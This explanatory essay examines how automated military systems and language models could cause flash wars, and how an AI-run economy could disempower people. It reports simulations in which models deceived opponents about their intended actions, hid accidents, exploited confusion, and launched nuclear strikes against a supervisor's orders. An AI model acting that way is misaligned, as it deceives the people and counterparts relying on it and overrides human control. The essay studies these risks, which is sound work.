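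Uncrewed systems therefore seem to lower the loop gain of an exchange, so the exchange is more likely to die out. This fits the RAND game, where tension jumped once people died. But states may also take more risks with machines. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that Lin-Greenberg sees a "moral hazard", because drones make it easier to start a confrontation, and expects more frequent clashes of lower intensity. If a clash over a drone is one tenth as likely to escalate as a clash over a crewed aircraft, the benefit disappears once there are ten times as many clashes. In the RAND game, China may have thought that sinking uncrewed ships was low-risk, but it led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

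The drone teams' plans were also less restrained than the results suggest. One team threatened military retaliation for any further attack and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots back in danger. Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state could lose patience after repeated attacks on its drones.

His findings apply to a flash war only indirectly. The games had one side, a fixed script and remotely piloted drones, so machines made none of the decisions. The officers showed restraint because they thought the loss of a machine did not justify a war. An automatic system would treat crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently only if it were programmed to, and its sensors would have to detect whether the aircraft it had lost, or was about to hit, had anyone on board.

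### What travel time can and cannot prevent

As Tousley argued in his interview with Scharre, missiles and ships take time to move, however fast the computers are. If each side waits for the other's missiles to land before it responds, each round lasts as long as the missiles' flight. If that flight takes 20 minutes, people who need 10 minutes to step in can stop the exchange before the first round ends.

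An automated system does not have to wait that long, because it can respond as soon as it detects a launch. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and each side takes one minute to detect the other's launch and answer it. Each side could then launch ten times before the first missile landed. Few missiles can be recalled after launch, so travel time is a safeguard only as long as states do not let machines launch on warning.

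Even without launch on warning, travel time offers little protection in a few kinds of fighting. Malicious code can cross the world in under a second, and lasers and jamming signals travel at the speed of light. Opposing drones may be a few hundred metres apart, and warships in a crisis sometimes sail within sight of each other. In such a clash, several automatic exchanges could occur before an officer understood the first.

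Such a clash would also use up the available weapons quickly. A ship that carries 90 missiles and fires ten at a time has none left after nine salvos. Cyberattacks do not run out in the same way, although a defender can often fix the flaw that an attacker exploited. A local clash can become a large war only if somebody sends more forces, and moving them takes hours or days.

It could still become a large war in three ways. The simplest is that leaders choose to escalate. Leaders on both sides might have lost hundreds of sailors within minutes without knowing why. In a tabletop exercise that Breaking Defense (2024) described, the United States and China both sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea. Remote control limits what operators can perceive even when the connection works, so leaders might not know clearly how the shooting began. In the fictional flash war by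 Price and colleagues, leaders choose to escalate in much the same confusion.

The second way is through plans made in advance. If a regional command has standing orders to attack enemy airfields when it loses a ship, a local clash that sinks one sets off the larger plan. People made that choice, but months earlier and without knowing the circumstances. A war could then spread without any new human decision if every level of command had pre-delegated its authority. Pre-delegation to human officers would leave more chances for somebody to act as Petrov did.

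The third way is by mistake. Some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. If an automated cyberattack meant for conventional forces disabled part of a nuclear warning network, the other side might read it as preparation for a nuclear first strike. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green would call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but crosses an enemy's red line without knowing it. They use "accidental escalation" for unintended acts, such as a misfire. They know of no accidental war between states, though accidents have often raised tensions.

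A large war that no human chose would therefore require states to automate much more than they are known to have done. A fast clash that pushes frightened leaders into choosing war would require much less automation, and weapons now in service might be enough.

### Rules on human control

The rules on human control are clearest for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These are political statements that either government could drop, and they do not cover the conventional clashes in which a flash war would probably start.

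US policy on other weapons is looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as amended in 2017, set conditions for them but did not ban them. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. President Trump has since revoked a 2023 executive order that reinforced those principles and has made deregulation the preferred route to leadership in AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

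A deactivation switch lets a state stop only its own weapons, so it raises the same trust problem as the circuit breakers that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose.

International talks on autonomous weapons have produced little. States began them in 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2019 their expert group endorsed guiding principles that included human supervision. Midway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

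The talks broke down on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States as well as Russia. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, and the consensus requirement lets any member block it.

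Horowitz proposes a more modest Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about how they deploy machine-learning systems, and could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. About sixty countries have already endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

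An incidents agreement should be easier to reach than a ban, because no government has to give up a weapon or let inspectors read its code. It would help in the hours after two ships' automatic defences fired at each other, when one government needs to tell another that a machine malfunctioned. Officers who had spent years exchanging reports of smaller malfunctions would have some basis for judging whether to believe that explanation. The agreement would not stop the ships from firing, since even a quick phone call takes minutes.

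## What language models do in simulated crises

Wargames with human players show how officers treat a lost drone or a puzzling blockade, but not how a machine would respond to its opponent. To study that, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Their experiments mainly examine whether each response provokes a larger one, which is one condition for a flash war. A few also show how a model reacts to an error.

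### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight countries, all run by copies of one language model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

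The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4. All five models had positive average scores after the first day, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

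"Escalation" in this study includes much behaviour that is far from violent. One peaceful gesture and one show of strength add up to a score of 2, which counts as escalation. Most of the increases in score between the first and last days were also too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7%.

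Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from scholarship on international relations, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they end. They did not test this idea. Two years later, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a wargame with AI players and still considered the source of the escalation unknown. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger of escalation, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

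*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts worked in 48 teams. Each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia, and had to plan what to do next. The models received the same briefings and simulated whole teams of advisers.

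GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Even after a de-escalatory first move, human teams still had a 65% chance of making an aggressive second one, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

The models were bad at imitating different kinds of people. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human players, but it matters less for the study of flash wars, where the question is how the machines themselves behave.

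### Payne's nuclear tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

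On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 described actions, which Payne had privately ranked from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack. Saying that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" ranked at 125, and a limited nuclear strike at 450. Whichever side chose the higher-ranked action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

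Payne reports that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use. This may be too high, because he counted every action ranked 450 or above, including two threats, ranked 850 and 950. King's College London applied the figure to threats instead in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, a critical essay on such experiments, Panda and Reddie (2026) quote press descriptions of "bloodthirsty" AI. Only one of the 21 games included a deliberate all-out nuclear attack, which Gemini launched.

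Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes. After actions ranked 450 or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. These figures do not show that the loop gain was above 1, because an opponent who stayed at the same level also counts as not having de-escalated.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest choice was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions somewhat alarming, but the scoring gave the models little reason to concede anything, because a concession lost territory and deaths did not count against the winner. The result shows that models will fight hard for the kind of victory they are given, and a military might well give them a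 similar goal. They might still have accepted a compromise if the scoring had rewarded peace.

### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

In one game, the two countries competed for mineral deposits that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

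Payne suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule out escalation, though he says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a test without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it is.

But the deadlines came with different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. One briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another said that "all options must be considered". The mineral game had no such prompt, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered. These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. Payne's games did not test the effect of having only seconds to respond, as a system might in a flash war.

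### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also added random accidents. When a model chose an action ranked 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The simulation identified the change to the model as an accident, but showed the opponent only the more severe action.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. Payne's prompts encouraged models to consider disclosing accidents, but no model ever told its opponent that an action had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Some models tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it had a "madman" window, in which its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

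This is the closest these experiments come to the start of a flash war, when one side makes an error and the other sees an attack. The opponents' guess that an escalation was deliberate was often reasonable, although Payne says they made the well-known human mistake of blaming character for something circumstances had caused. When Claude chose actions ranked above 500, it went further than it had announced 60% of the time. Even if 10% of all those actions were accidents, at least five in six of the times it went further were deliberate. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because a player that often deceives its opponent could also lie about accidents.

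Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the other, but the simulation turned each into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. An online post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, examines how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. Its title comes from the ratio of two accidental all-out attacks to one deliberate one, which depends heavily on the accident rate he chose.

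The accidents happened only after a player had chosen a nuclear-level action, so they cannot show whether an error could start a crisis. Only three games had no accidents, too few to compare against to learn how much errors worsen a crisis.

One of Payne's scenarios came closer to a false alarm. The briefing said that the opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In a game against Gemini, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could trigger the war Claude was trying to prevent. Like Petrov, it doubted the warning, and it opened by returning its forces to their original positions, though it later escalated and won. When Gemini faced GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, it launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, but by then GPT-5.2 had given it real reasons for alarm, including nuclear strikes.

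### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play whole games. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the US military.

Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises that might escalate and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

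In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

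How often models recommended a nuclear option depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. The rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too. When advising China, for instance, some models cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

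Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Some disagreements were minor, such as whether to threaten conventional force or use it. But for 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

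### Why the two studies give different pictures

Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models alone cannot explain their different results. The studies' designs also differed in several ways.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues, crisis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lead a country through a crisis | Recommend one action |
| Opponent | Another model | None |
| Goal | Win territory | No score or winner |
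| Options | 30 | 5 |
| Nuclear threats or use | At least 40% of choices | 8% to 23% of answers |
| Nuclear use | At most 11% of choices | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's headline figure of 95% is the share of games in which either player ever reached a certain level. An average game had about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The limits in the table, calculated from Payne's published counts, allow a fairer comparison, in which his models are still more aggressive.

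Repeated play probably explains some of the remaining difference, because each hostile act gives the opponent a reason for another. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models. The models accepted more harm to civilians as a conflict went on, a change that researchers could not detect by asking a single question. The average on his measure of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

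The roles and rewards also differed. Payne told one player that its leader was unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and some briefings warned that backing down would make allies defect. Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice and gave no reward for winning. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately. Several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Experiments framed as games may therefore overstate how willing a model would be to recommend a real attack.

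Fixed options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. In those cases, they usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions, as in diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's longer list allowed finer distinctions, but it still included no option to trade concessions with the other side.

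Which design is better depends on the purpose. The benchmark is more like a general asking an AI adviser for a recommendation, while Payne's game is more like an automated system in a continuing exchange. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author prefers concrete cases, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, combined with evidence from human exercises.

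### Predicting an opponent's machine

Suppose a state gets an exact copy of its rival's model and asks it five times how it would respond to a naval blockade. If the model threatens nuclear war 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five answers will include that threat. The state would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a response that occurs 1% of the time, it would need 299.

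Even that assumes the state knows exactly what information and instructions its rival would give the model. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that rewording a crisis prompt could change a model's decision. So even if rivals showed each other their algorithms, which Scharre thought unlikely, neither could be sure of predicting what the other's language model would do.

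Jensen and colleagues deliberately left randomness in the models' answers. A military could reduce it, but more consistent answers are not necessarily more restrained. Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs for 72% of crisis prompts, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

A long record of restraint can also mislead opponents. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had acted less aggressively than it threatened to, so Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose the tactical nuclear strikes that an accident turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had based its prediction on earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

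An unpredictable machine could make a crisis more dangerous even if it never attacks, because a rival that can't rule out a sudden strike has more reason to feel the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these experiments gave a model command of real weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. According to Drinkall, the US project Thunderforge uses language models to draft military plans under human oversight. The experiments do not show how much harm bad advice would do, because none included a human commander who could accept or reject it. A commander might follow the advice too readily because of automation bias, or might stop trusting the system after an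 extreme recommendation.

The models also worked from written briefings rather than sensor data. An early-warning system has to distinguish a missile from sunlight on a cloud in a satellite image, and a language model might reason well about a warning that is false because another system got this wrong. The automatic defences now on ships are much simpler programs, so a language model's behaviour in a simulated nuclear crisis is weak evidence of how those defences would respond to each other.

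No one measured exchanges at machine speed either. Each game moved on only after every model had finished, and Rivera and colleagues had actions take effect immediately. The results therefore give some evidence of how strongly each side responds, but not of how many rounds could happen before a person stepped in. Payne's models wrote about 1,200 words of reasoning per player on each turn. A commander would need roughly five minutes to read that, which would be far too slow if the system acted every few seconds.

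In some simulations, a language model also acted as referee. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that this can create escalation, because a model's wording determines both what a player attempts and the outcome. If the referee describes a naval exercise as a threatening move, other countries may respond to a threat that no player intended. Matlin argues that militaries should use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI advisers, and should not treat a good performance as proof of safety. Such games can reveal a failure like a nuclear strike in a single run, but cannot rule it out even after a hundred peaceful runs.

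A closer test of a flash war would give one side a false radar reading, let both systems respond in real time, and put a person on each side who could stop them. Researchers could then compare these games with games that had no false reading, and measure how much the error grew and how long people took to halt it.

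## When production and trade no longer need people

In a flash war, people have too little time to step in. An autonomous economy would take years to form, and people could interrupt it at many points along the way, so this scenario has to explain why they eventually could not. It is not enough for AI to do most of the work. An economy is autonomous in the strong sense only if:

- AI systems make most of the decisions about what to produce, buy and sell;
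- AI-run producers can supply all of each other's inputs without human work (closure);
- people cannot redirect or stop the producers at a price they would be willing to pay.

Each condition can hold without the others. If software picks every trade an investment fund makes, AI is making the decisions, but people still run the power stations and repair the servers, and the owners can close the fund. A group of robot mines and factories might need no human work, but its owner could still switch it off. People run the world's electricity grids today but could hardly switch them off, because too many people would die. People can therefore lose control of machines that still require human work, if they depend on those machines too much to shut them down.

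### A test for closure

Economists have long been able to check whether a group of industries can run on its own output. In the 1930s Wassily Leontief drew up tables showing how much of each industry's product the other industries use. In 1937 John von Neumann published a model of an economy that makes goods out of other goods, and worked out how fast it could grow. Neither was writing about AI. The example below is an illustration with invented numbers.

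Suppose there are two industries, machines and energy, with these needs:

| | Per unit of machines produced | Per unit of energy produced |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Energy used up | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Making 100 units of each product uses up 40 + 30 = 70 machines and 20 + 50 = 70 units of energy. The economy gets back 100 for every 70 it puts in, so if it reinvests everything, it grows by about 43% each period.

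The ratio of 0.7 is the largest eigenvalue of the table. Call the table A, and let x be the list of amounts produced, so that Ax is the list of inputs used up. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some mix of products satisfies:

Ax = λx

With that mix, the input of each product is λ times its output. For this table, λ² − 0.9λ + 0.14 = 0, so λ is 0.7 or 0.2. Only the larger value matters, because the smaller one would require a negative amount of one product. The system can grow on its own output only if this larger value, the largest eigenvalue, is below 1, and its growth rate is then 1/λ − 1.

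This table leaves out the people who repair the equipment. Suppose robots replace them, but they are clumsy and go through a lot of parts and power:

| | Per unit of machines produced | Per unit of energy produced |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Energy used up | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The largest eigenvalue is now about 1.14. The system needs 114 units of input for every 100 units of output, so without outside help it shrinks by about 12% each period. AI could be making every decision in both versions, which differ only in who does the repairs and how much input the repairs require.

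If robot repair needed a third less of both inputs, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.99 and the system could sustain itself. An ordinary cost reduction can therefore bring about closure, and it might go unnoticed. Firms might keep employing people for years after they stopped needing them, because people were cheaper for some jobs.

The test assumes that recipes never change and that land and ore never run out. It does not measure whether people could stop the system.

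Von Neumann counted the food and other necessities that workers consume as inputs to production, so the economy in his model has to feed people to keep going. An economy that reaches closure, where production and trade no longer need people, can keep going without feeding them.

### The work that still needs hands

A real economy's table would have thousands of rows, and closure fails if there is even one essential input that machines cannot supply. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to closure. If AI did 99% of the work and only people could do an essential 1%, production would still stop without them. In a chapter on the long-run economics of artificial general intelligence, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) calls this "bottleneck" work and separates it from "supplementary" work, which growth can do without.

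In 2026, AI-run producers are a long way from operating without human labour. Claude may write most of Anthropic's code, but people still build the data centres, string the power lines and replace failed parts. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines with about 100,000 parts each, which technicians assemble and maintain at the chipmaker's plant. Robots do some of the work at nearly every stage, but no supply chain runs from the mine to the finished chip without people.

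This dependence gives people less power than it might seem to. A technician who refuses to work for an AI-run firm achieves little if the firm can hire another. To stop production, most people with the skill would have to refuse together and hold out for longer than the spare parts lasted.

### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) gives the best-known account of how companies might reach closure. In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon manages staff directly, and companies that hold back from automating fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with each other, joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that can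 run "with no input from companies outside the web".

People have little to complain about at first. The companies replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell goods very cheaply. They also switch from banks, which are too slow, to digital currencies, leaving regulators without a paper trail. Courts can do little because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines do not need.

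Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to avoid losing the companies' business, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. In a much faster version, software organisations hire about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses, then replace them with robots and give them generous payoffs. The carpenters have leverage because their work is a bottleneck, but they have no reason to use it.

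All the versions end the same way, and Critch thinks this is because competitive pressure drives them. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It also does not matter who walks in front.

If this is right, fixing or shutting down one company would not help, because another would take its place. Critch wants both AI systems that care about people's survival and agreements that reduce the pressure to compete. He credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea, an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people and gradually stop serving human values.

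The hardest part of closure is getting robots that can build almost anything from raw materials. Critch introduces these robots in one sentence and does not explain how they would overcome bottlenecks like the ones in chipmaking. That may be reasonable for a story set "someday", but readers can't use it to judge how near closure is.

### Christiano's objection

In the discussion under Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, challenged a different step in the argument. Critch's companies roughly "maximise production", he argued, but shareholders do not want production for its own sake. A company whose AI served its shareholders would still automate, trade with other automated companies and invest heavily, but the profits would belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on what they wanted. Christiano asked at what point such a company would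 use its resources against them.

Christiano argued that if drinking water ran short, AI systems working for people who need water would try as hard to secure it as they try to secure electricity for factories. An AI chief executive who saw trouble coming would tell the board. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they do not do what their owners want.

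Critch replied with a story in which an AI chief executive at first checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. As in the delegation games, every board would like all of them to slow down, but they fail to agree to do it.

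Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners care about and the losses compound, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million. But if the owners fully correct the drift after every 100 decisions, they never lose more than 1%, so the danger in his reply comes from dropping the meetings.

Christiano answered that an AI system which keeps its owners happy with each decision, while drifting further from what they really want, is a clear case of misalignment. He and Critch were therefore disagreeing partly about what the word "misalignment" covers, but they also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano thought the easiest way to reduce the danger was to make each AI system serve its principal better. Critch expected companies to work on that anyway, and thought an additional researcher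 could do more good by helping companies and states reach agreements.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

The dispute depends on how much companies would lose by looking after people. Christiano thinks this costs very little compared with what an automated economy could produce, so companies that do it would fall behind extremely slowly. He imagined an owner who reinvests 95% of their income while the average is 99%. He estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where everyone earns the same return, it would fall by only about 31%.

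Slow decisions could reduce growth much more. If consulting people makes a company take twice as long as a rival to double in size, it grows only 100-fold while the rival grows 10,000-fold. If they started out equal, the company ends up 1% as large as its rival. So it matters a great deal whether human control reduces a company's growth rate by a few percent or by half. Nobody has measured the effect, and it probably depends on how people exercise control. A board that sets goals once a month and audits a sample of decisions would slow a company far less than one that approves every deal.

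The owners of the slower company are still 100 times richer than they were. They are harmed only if the larger company can use its size against them, perhaps by outbidding them for land and water, changing the law or taking their property by force. Christiano also expected such competition to do harm mostly through insecure property rights or war. Critch's ending therefore requires a failure of law or politics as well as competition between firms.

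### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that failure might happen. It argues that people keep large institutions on their side partly through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly through implicit control, because states and markets need people to function. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, they may stop working, paying taxes or serving in the army.

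If AI takes over that work, the implicit control weakens even though no law has changed. Suppose a government gets 70 of every 100 units of tax from people's work. A strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it 7 units. If AI-run companies pay 95 of every 100 units, the same strike costs it half a unit. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of a series called "The Intelligence Curse", similarly argues that labour-replacing AI would give society less reason to care about people and would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

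Restrepo's chapter supports the economic part of this argument, assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages end up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though workers need not become poorer. For example, if labour and computing each contribute 50 units to an economy and computing's contribution then grows tenfold, workers still earn 50 units, but their share falls from half to 9%.

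Some economists expect people to keep their jobs through comparative advantage. They argue that even if AI is better at everything, its time is limited, so it is more efficient to leave some tasks to people. Jan Kulveit objects in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that an AI system's time is not limited, because its owner can start another copy. Comparative advantage would still hold, but human pay could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

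Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. For example, AI-run companies might pay for media that makes handing over more decisions seem sensible, and voters might then support laws that speed up the handover. In the worst case, humans permanently lose their influence even though no AI system ever tried to seize power.

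### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. The question is fair, since even a large majority of voters cannot quickly have a particular data centre shut down. But the argument requires only that institutions respond to people, which they can do without anyone being in charge of them.

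Cowen's other argument is harder to answer. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, and he expects AI systems to be just as disunited. He thinks systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, and that cheap copies of good models should spread ownership widely. He therefore considers lasting checks and balances much more likely than disempowerment.

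But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe does not depend on collusion. Each company can stop hiring people for its own reasons, and each government can come to rely on other sources of revenue. Cowen's point applies more to what happens afterwards, when people are no longer useful but nobody has organised to take anything from them.

Pensioners are an encouraging example. They do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence in many democracies because they vote. But the states that protect them still need their children's labour. Oil-rich countries are closer to an economy that doesn't need people, since their governments can live on revenue that few citizens help to produce. Several oil monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, remained one. Its example suggests that institutions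 can survive the loss of one reason for having them, at least when they are strong beforehand and most people still work.

Losing influence might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost power during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison is less reassuring when humans are in the aristocrats' position, although many aristocrats stayed rich. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, who needed the same air and water they did, while AI systems may not.

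### Whether owning the machines is enough

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed criticism. Davidson accepts that people will lose their wages, but argues that some of them will own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners could also have capable AI systems invest for them. The likely result is a small group of extremely powerful people, which Davidson considers a serious danger but a different one from gradual disempowerment.

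For everyone to lose power, the leaders of a few states and companies would have to lose it too. Davidson doubts that they would let this happen if truthful AI advisers were warning them. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make cooperation easier. He guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

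Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. AI systems might similarly serve a state or company as an institution, while the people nominally in charge are left to approve its decisions. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to those two. This history looks more like a forcible takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual, unnoticed loss of power.

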